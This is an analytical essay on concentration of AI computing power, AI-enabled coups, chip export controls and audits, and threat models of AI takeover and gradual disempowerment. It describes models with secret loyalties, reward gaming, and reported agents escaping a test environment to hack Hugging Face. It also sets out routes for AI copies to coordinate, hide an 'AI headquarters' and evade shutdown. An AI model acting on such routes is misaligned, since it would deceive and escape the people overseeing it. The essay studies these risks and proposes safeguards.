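Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, and that share had been falling.

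Most of the hardware is also in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The estimate uses customs records and production data, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so it includes chips made in China. China's share by ownership is lower, perhaps partly because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and stops at the end of 2025.

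Neither figure shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these machines remotely.

### Owners, users and developers

One company may own a chip, another may rent it, and a third may have developed the model that runs on it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic decides what to run on them. Unlike SpaceXAI, Anthropic can also retrain or withdraw its model Claude. But SpaceXAI develops competing models and could refuse to renew the lease.

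The company that develops a model doesn't always control the computers that run it. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, which it runs in its own data centers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't control those machines. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model, and the developer can't take it back.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all the hardware they use. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

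| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million | SpaceX |

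Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running at the time. Most of the rest served smaller developers, other cloud customers and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google's AI lab used only about a third of what Google owned. Epoch AI (2026) explains that Google rents out much of its hardware or needs it for other products.

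Therefore, no single developer had more than about 11 percent of the running chips, but that could change quickly. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five.

### Why rulers have needed other people

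Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

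*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this episode as an example of how people's refusals limit a leader's power. It argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could seize power without persuading many people to help. Strikes would also lose their force if employers could replace the strikers with AI. The danger would exist even in established democracies, where coups have been rare.

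Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company might have. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, and they count each chip at its eight-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation:

copies = 10^8 × (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.4 ÷ FLOP/s for one brain

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that makes 80 million copies. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives roughly 1 million to 10 billion. The chip forecast is in line with recent growth, since OpenAI's fleet would reach 100 million chips in spring 2030 if it grew 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2025.

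The US government has somewhat more than 3 million civilian employees and active-duty troops. 80 million copies of an AI run by one company could outnumber them many times over, although the company's chips would have only about 1 percent of the computing power needed for parity with humanity. A leader would need to replace only the people whose cooperation the government depends on. Parity is therefore a poor warning sign for this danger, which could arrive much earlier.

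It could also arrive much later, or never, because the AI's abilities and the supply of robots are more uncertain than the number of copies. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They acknowledge that the AI of April 2025 fell far short of this. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an automated army would also need a huge number of machines, which data centers don't provide.

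### How AI could come to serve a few people

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader before anyone plans a coup. Suppose an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the president, but nobody has decided which takes priority. If the president gives an illegal order, the robots might carry it out. Writing a better rule is hard because a robot may not have enough information to judge whether an order is legal, and in a constitutional crisis even the courts may disagree. During a war or other emergency, governments may also deploy such systems before testing them properly.

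An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though the deception was crude and easy to find. Davidson and colleagues worry more about a company in which AI does most of the research. Few employees would then see how the company trains each new model, and a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors. The company might eventually sell those successors to the government or the army.

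This is the most speculative of the three, because detection methods should improve too. Outside auditors would still be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did, or if it refused to show them its training data.

Exclusive access is closer to what already happens. Companies use new models internally for months before they release them, and they may never release a model that is very good at hacking or designing weapons. Today, many employees work with the unreleased models. If AI did their research instead, a company might need to give only a few executives access. Outsiders might then not know what the company's best model could do.

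A lead of a few months could also become more important. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years do at recent rates. A competitor four months behind would then be as far behind as one three years behind is now.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers publish rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and that several independent groups test whether the systems follow them. Auditors should look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Security should be strict enough that even senior executives can't secretly alter a model or obtain a version without safeguards. Developers should also disclose how they use their computing power and what their models can do, and give several independent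 groups access to their most capable systems.

Governments should require these measures through laws and purchasing contracts, and hire enough technical staff to check compliance. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. Armies should buy from several suppliers, so that one supplier's disloyal systems would face others that still obeyed the law. This protection would work even if nobody had found the secret loyalty, but it would fail if all the suppliers had used the same compromised AI to design their products.

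A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards beforehand. Davidson and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that no leader can remove all of the safeguards alone, and that some people will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. They also think today's leaders have reason to agree on limits while none of them knows who would benefit without them.

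Sharing access is also risky, because it gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous model. But a company that keeps a model secret so that terrorists can't use it also increases its executives' advantage over everyone else. Giving access to courts, legislatures and selected auditors would reduce that advantage with less risk than releasing the model to the public.

### When a small lead grows

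MacAskill and Moorhouse add that power could become more concentrated without a coup. A company or country that was briefly ahead could buy up mineral supplies and the best sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, or influence new regulations in its favour. It might already own what its competitors needed by the time they caught up technically.

Economic growth could also widen a lead. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but one is a period ahead of the other. With steady growth, in which an economy's size is e^t after t periods, the leader always stays 2.7 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider growth that keeps accelerating:

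size = e^(t^2)

leader's size ÷ follower's size = e^((t + 1)^2 − t^2) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader is 2.7 times as large as the follower at the start, 20 times as large after one period and almost 150 times as large after two, even though the follower follows exactly the same path one period behind. If authoritarian governments can ignore environmental rules or make their people save more, their economies might grow faster than those of democracies and pull ahead in this way.

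This is a toy example, and its most questionable assumption is that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, countries copy one another's inventions, which is usually cheaper than developing them. But copying takes time, and the example shows why a delay that hardly matters at 2 percent growth could matter a great deal in an economy that doubled every year.

Davidson and colleagues mention that a company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI could in theory reinvest its profits and grow faster than everyone else until it owned most of its country's resources, perhaps without ever breaking a law. They leave this possibility out of their main analysis. It would require the government not to tax the company heavily, break it up or change the law.

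### Rivals, open models and governments

No developer currently has a large lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The margins are sometimes too small to be sure of the order. For example, Epoch AI gives Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A company that tried to use its AI to seize power would face competitors with almost equally good AI, and governments could use those competitors' models to investigate it.

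Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink, mainly because training keeps getting more expensive. But they also list evidence against this. Of the models that cost the most to train, those from 2000 to 2020 came from four groups, and those since 2020 from more than twenty. Developers can also catch up with less computing power than the leaders used, and rising profits may attract new companies. Davidson and colleagues consider this evidence weaker than the case for concentration, but it fits the close competition in late 2026 fairly well.

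Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further check. They trailed the best closed models by about four months between January and June 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. At the current pace of progress, a four-month monopoly on an ability is a limited advantage.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone the hardware to run it, however. Someone who runs an open model on a thousand H100s has about 1/1,700 of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and can run proportionally fewer copies. Open models also make dangerous abilities available to more people. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the web browser Firefox to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. But defenders could use the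 same model to find weaknesses first.

The strongest check on a company is the state. A large data center sits in a known place and draws as much electricity as a city. The company that runs it depends on power lines, permits, courts that enforce its contracts and police who protect its property. A government can cut off the electricity, prosecute the executives or take over the site, and controlling a great deal of computing power does not give the company an army to resist with.

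But the state's power does not protect against a leader who uses the state to take control. A president who commanded loyal automated forces would control the AI, the soldiers and the police. Courts, legislatures and rules about who can give orders to military AI would then have to provide the protection, and the people who enforce those rules would have to keep some force of their own.

### Would a pause concentrate power?

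Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to pause its development or bring it into one central project. Either policy could worsen the concentration of power. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), the programmer George Hotz, who writes as geohot, says he would support a pause if it could happen by magic, but fears that a real one would centralise power. He also praises companies that publish their models' weights, which let him run a capable model on his own machines.

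Somebody would have to enforce a pause on AI training. An agency that decides who may use large numbers of chips would have power over everyone who needs them, and governments may exempt their own military projects. A pause would also leave existing models in use, so the companies with the best models when it began would keep their advantage.

A pause could also have the opposite effect, because it would stop the leader from getting further ahead and give competitors time to catch up, if they could still work with smaller models. The effect would depend on who enforced the pause, whether the limits applied to governments too, and whether outsiders could check that everyone complied.

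The case against a single national project is stronger. Such a project would remove the competing developers and might leave no other organisation with AI good enough to audit it. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks, such as the theft of dangerous models. If a government does create one, they recommend dividing authority over it and sharing access to its systems.

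### Why governments regulate chips

Computing power is easier for governments to control than the other things AI needs. A million chips can't cross a border unnoticed, but a stolen copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives, and researchers can take a new training method with them to another company. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power. A government can therefore require a few companies to report or limit their sales instead of watching every programmer.

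Regulators in the European Union measure the total computation used to train a model, while those in the United States measure the speed of the chips that somebody controls, and the two measures are not interchangeable.

### Europe's training threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

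The threshold is a total of 10^25 FLOP, regardless of how quickly the developer's chips perform them. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach it in three days and a thousand would reach it in nine and a half months, but the resulting models would fall under the same rules. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, so the threshold is roughly the computation that ten people's brains do by the age of 30. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used four times the threshold.

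The threshold also doesn't limit how many copies of the model a company runs after training. A small firm with a thousand chips and a large one with ten million could use the same model, with the same training total. For questions about power, the number of copies matters at least as much as that total.

Better algorithms make a fixed computation threshold less effective over time. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, well below the threshold.

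The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per H100, a training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation costs about $19 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. If rents stayed the same and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same performance would cost about $2 million two years later.

How serious this problem is depends on the purpose of the threshold. If regulators want to cover the leading developers' newest models, 10^25 will still do so, because those developers keep increasing the computation they use. If regulators are worried about one particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep covering every model that had it. It would soon apply to thousands of small projects, most of them harmless. Tests of what a model can do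 would be a better guide, but regulators can only run them once the model exists.

### America's limits on chips and remote access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could get around those limits by renting chips in other countries, which the earlier rules generally allowed, as Epoch AI noted. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency (BIS, 2026).

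Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the details. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 at 16 bits, the calculation is:

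1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The American limit is therefore on computing speed, and is equivalent to about 750 H100s. A customer could stay within it and still train a model that reaches Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but at 40 percent utilisation this would take almost 13 months. The rule counts the chips in linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid it simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

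This approach depends on who uses the chips rather than who owns them or where they are, which makes it harder to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but they can't see who is using a data center in Malaysia over the internet. The government must rely on data center operators to know who their customers are and which companies own those customers.

Smuggling also continues. Epoch AI cites an estimate that traders moved more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but thinks smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to approach the American total. Chinese companies can also buy chips from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Export controls don't stop those sales and may increase them.

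The rule could also concentrate computing power within the group of countries that can still buy chips. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company could then find it easier than a Malaysian one to build a data center in Malaysia. The policy limits a foreign rival's access to AI, but it may also increase the share of chips held by the five American companies that already own most of them.

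### Audits of the developers

Audits might reveal whether a model has a secret loyalty or who inside a company has access to it, which chip counts can't do. In September 2026, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At a meeting on December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines.

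Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by December 31 each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

The agreement is not law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing its deadlines. The auditors could therefore have the same weakness as METR has at Anthropic, because each company would control its auditor's access and could replace the auditor. Accounting firms also depend on the businesses they audit, but the law sets what they must examine, and they can lose their licences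 if they ignore fraud.

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would need to see the training data and the inside of the model, and to know that the audited version was the one in use. The auditor would also need records of what executives had asked the company's best systems to do, to find out who could misuse those systems. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse both requests, so voluntary audits are likely to be weakest where the danger of a coup is greatest.

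## Could people lose power to the AI systems themselves?

Davidson and colleagues describe coups that leave a few people ruling everyone else, but other writers worry that the AI systems themselves could end up in charge. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes blog, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that a large enough population of AI systems could overpower humanity by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI rebelled, because companies, culture and governments would stop needing them.

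### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky argues that the danger of an AI takeover doesn't depend on an AI far more intelligent than any person inventing weapons that nobody could foresee, which is how many takeover stories start. The AI in his essay can do anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer, but nothing more. He compares such systems to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet.

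The argument has four premises:

1. **Numbers:** several hundred million copies or more are running.
2. **Shared aims:** the copies want something that requires taking control from people.
3. **Coordination:** they can act together before people stop them.
4. **Resources:** they can get computers, money and eventually weapons that people can't switch off or take back.

Karnofsky argues for the other three but assumes shared aims, asking readers to suppose that people keep building such systems "for some weird reason". He therefore concludes only that AI systems like these could defeat humanity if they tried. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

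### Would there be enough copies?

Karnofsky assumed that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. At that rate, the AI chips sold by mid-2026, running at peak speed, could support about 310 million copies. The world therefore already has roughly enough hardware for his starting population, but not the software, because the best models still can't do most remote jobs reliably.

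Several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky expects the number to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

Numbers alone wouldn't win a conflict, though, since a hundred million AI systems without bodies couldn't guard a building or repair a power line themselves. Karnofsky responds that they could pay or threaten people to help them, or operate robots and military equipment remotely.

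### Would the copies want the same thing?

Copies of one model have the same weights, so a harmful aim in one would probably be in the others too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a world with up to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best models. He counts all these copies as about ten minds, whose values would decide almost everything.

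Christiano has suggested that training might give models a harmful aim. He worries that it rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A capable model that aimed mainly for a high score might try to gain control over whoever does the grading.

But copies with the same aim don't necessarily pursue the same outcome. Two copies of a chess program both aim to win, so they are opponents when they play each other. If each copy sought a high score for its own work, the copies might compete for computing power or expose one another's cheating. They would be more likely to cooperate if they were all trying to bring about the same change in the world. Even rivals might cooperate to stop people from switching them all off.

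### Could they coordinate without anyone noticing?

The copies could communicate easily, and Karnofsky suggests they could open email accounts. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents worked together to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, in which people could later read what they had planned.

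A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. If each copy independently has some chance of warning people, then:

chance that no copy warns anyone = (1 − chance for each copy)^(number of copies)

If each copy has a one in a million chance of revealing the secret, a million copies have a 37 percent chance of keeping it, and ten million have almost no chance. But copies of the same model don't decide independently. If one keeps quiet, the others may too, for the same reasons. And if one does warn people, they may not believe it.

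Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution. People who oppose a government mostly wait until they see a real chance of winning, and then the change can be very fast. AI systems could likewise behave well for years while people gave them more responsibility. They might need to communicate very little during that time if each copy worked out separately that it should wait.

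### Could people switch them off?

If an attack became obvious, people could cut the power to the main data centers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AI systems would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run computers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AI systems might take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work.

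This second route depends on poor computer security, and there is recent evidence of that. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. AI as good as skilled programmers could probably find such weaknesses too.

Hiding a huge population would be much harder. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 310 million copies would need about 31 gigawatts, as much as 28 data centers the size of New Carlisle. A hidden site would have to be far smaller:

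10 megawatts × 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^19 FLOP/s

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would run 100,000 copies at Karnofsky's figure, 10,000 at Carlsmith's central estimate, or about 4,000 if each needed as much hardware as a copy of Fable 5. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population might fit in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, but on 2026 hardware this site would hold only as many copies as a town or small city has people. Money would be less of a problem, because the hardware costs about $240 million a year to rent, and each of 100,000 copies would have to earn only $2,400 a year to cover it.

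The copies would also depend on people for repairs and new chips, but less urgently than for electricity. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. A power cut would stop them all as soon as the backup supply ran out.

Until robots can run power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon destroy itself. This is a strong argument against extinction in the near future, but a weaker one against a takeover, because AI systems that controlled weapons or essential networks could force people to keep the power on.

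### Could other AI systems defend people?

People would also have AI to defend them. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't help if all their AI systems cooperated against humans. That would require systems from every major developer to share an aim, which is much less likely than copies of one model sharing an aim. If only one developer's AI turned against people, it would face equally capable systems backed by armies, police and nearly all the data centers.

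But the defence would have to keep working as developers released new models. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* notes that every later AGI must either be safe or be stopped by AGIs that already exist. If each new model had an independent 2 percent chance of being dangerous, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of the next fifty was dangerous.

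Whether defenders could stop an attack by AI systems would depend on how much easier attack is than defence. Defensive AI can repair software before an attacker finds the weakness, but it may not be able to protect people from a new disease quickly enough. The defensive AI could also be corrupt, and then people would be relying on their attackers for protection.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even if people prevented a violent AI takeover, they would still face what *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes as a second phase, in which they must keep control while AI becomes better than they are at nearly everything.

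Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could take over these roles one at a time by being cheaper or better, without any system trying to seize power.

In the economy, people would first lose wages and then their part in business decisions. Suppose companies that let AI decide everything grow by 20 percent a year, and those whose managers review important decisions grow by 15 percent. If the two groups start out the same size, the slower group's share of the combined total falls from half to 30 percent in 20 years and 11 percent in 50. Even managers who disliked giving up control might do it to keep up with competitors.

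In **culture**, AI would produce more and more of the stories, arguments and companionship that shape what people value. In the past, a society that adopted ideas that badly harmed its members would lose workers and soldiers, and might decline or be conquered. If machines did the work and the fighting, such ideas could spread without weakening the society. For example, if people came to believe that AI deserves to replace humanity, the economy would carry on as before.

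A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI as officials and police, would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their people and give them little say. Politicians might still formally make the laws, but AI would advise them on what to pass, draft the laws and explain existing ones. Human decisions might eventually seem slow, or even a security risk.

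Changes in each area could speed up changes in the others. As wages fell, a government would depend more on taxes from AI companies, which would give those companies more influence over its rules. The government might then stop requiring human approval for some decisions. Media written by AI could persuade voters that such approval was wasteful, and more companies would drop it.

Voters can normally restrain companies, and customers can punish them by shopping elsewhere. These checks would also weaken if people had less money, depended on AI for information and had little influence over the government.

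### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people can lose their wages without losing their income. If AI systems can't own property, the income they produce goes to whoever owns them, and some people will own a great deal. If AI systems were allowed to earn wages, governments could tax those wages. As long as people had most of the money, AI would produce culture for human customers, who could refuse to pay for what harmed them.

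Another question in the notes is why presidents and the heads of AI companies would allow themselves to lose power. If AI were aligned, meaning that it did what they intended, they could ask it where events were heading. There are few leading companies and countries, so their leaders might be able to agree on limits. The likely outcome would then be extreme inequality of power among people, rather than all people losing control. The notes rate scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

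This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but most people still could. A citizen with no shares and no job would have only a vote, and a vote matters only if the people or machines that control the police respect the result.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* doubts that even the owners of capital would keep their power, and compares them to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned nearly all of society's capital when the revolution began, but lost their dominance as industry created new sources of wealth. The comparison has a weakness, because the aristocrats lost power to factory owners, who could buy property and sit in parliament, while AI systems can do neither unless people change the law.

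Much of the disagreement comes from people using "aligned" to mean different things. An AI may do exactly what a company tells it to and still help that company mislead its customers. Another may please its user every day without warning them about a danger twenty years away. Either could contribute to gradual disempowerment without seeking power for itself.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses systems like these in its strongest version of the gradual disempowerment paper's argument. In this scenario, companies sell AI that flatters people, customers prefer it to AI that tells them unwelcome truths, and warnings sound like attacks from political opponents. To compete, people hand their affairs to AI systems that use over 99 percent of the resulting value for their own purposes and pass on the rest. The notes describe this scenario as coherent but express doubt that the change would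 go so far, because millions of AI researchers could work on alignment while it happened and employees of AI companies would want truthful advice for themselves.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or influence may strike, protest or elect governments that restrict AI. They may also react before those losses happen, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval caused by people's expectation of advanced AI.

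Such a reaction seems likely to some degree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But support for a slowdown may not produce one, and resistance would be most effective while employers and governments still needed people.

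### How experts judge the risk

Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

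A week later, in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk for the following year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps a third, unless development slowed. If nearly all the risk that year came from superintelligence, the two figures would imply at least a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would take control if it arrived. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

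*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario from the interview. Agents inside an AI company take control of the company, copy themselves outside it and spread until billions of highly capable copies control the internet's infrastructure. They then overthrow the government. If a billion copies shared all the AI chips expected by the end of 2026, each would have the computing power of about a twentieth of an H100, roughly a fiftieth of what a copy of Fable 5 may need. Billions of copies would therefore require much more efficient software or far more chips. Christiano expects AI research to speed up enormously, which might provide the software, but the scenario would then depend on that happening too.

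Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same danger in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's view of the pace of progress changed recently. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence of rapid progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that AI could run a secret campaign or keep control of a power grid.

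Other researchers have also given high figures. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Christiano on debate, sees about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News (2026). These estimates can't be compared directly with Christiano's, because his is for a takeover, which people could survive, and the estimates cover different periods.

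Other researchers expect slower change. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI improves its own software fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent, and thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. The two also disagree about how strongly the good behaviour of current models suggests that much more powerful ones would treat people well.

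*AI 2040: Plan A* also describes a future, one that Kokotajlo's group would prefer. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway improvement in AI, and each verifies that the other complies. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment.

Broader groups of forecasters have been more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its experts' forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI companies' leaders. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The panel may therefore have underestimated how fast AI would progress, though this doesn't show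 that it underestimated the risk of a takeover.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, an older study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12 percent. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so their answers don't show what a typical expert believes. With no record of past takeovers to calculate from, all these estimates depend heavily on judgement.

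### What would passing parity change?

Karnofsky's premise about numbers is the one most closely related to parity with humanity, but 310 million AI copies would equal only 4 percent of the world's population. Most people would take no part in a conflict, so AI systems wouldn't have to outnumber humanity to win.

AI systems could also gain influence over culture early. The newest Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 could generate about 1.3 quadrillion words a day when handling short requests, ten times as many as humanity would speak if everyone spoke 16,000 words a day. In practice the chips generated far less, and people would never read most of that much text, but there was enough computing power for AI to produce most of the world's text.

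| Premise | Why it could hold before parity | Why it could fail after parity |
|---|---|---|
| Enough copies | A few hundred million might be enough | The software might still fail at most jobs |
| Shared aims | Copies of one model could share an aim | Rival developers' models might want different things |
| Coordination | Small groups of agents have already managed it | One copy might expose the plan |
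| Secure resources | Human allies could provide computers and money | People might still control the electricity |
| Companies don't need people | AI could do the work more cheaply | Physical work might still need people |
| Culture stops serving people | AI could write most of what people read | People might reject harmful material |
| The state doesn't need citizens | AI companies could pay most of the taxes | Human soldiers might refuse orders |

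More hardware could make a takeover harder in one respect. Matching all human brains in 2032, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, would take 1 to 1.6 terawatts of electricity, and AI systems would have to control and repair the huge networks that supply it.

Limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger. Karnofsky considers a world in which people use only a tiny share of their chips for human-level AI. One escaped copy could still hack or rent other computers to run more copies of itself. The risk would depend on how much computing power the escaped AI could reach, and how well the owners of those computers protected them, rather than on how many copies people chose to run.
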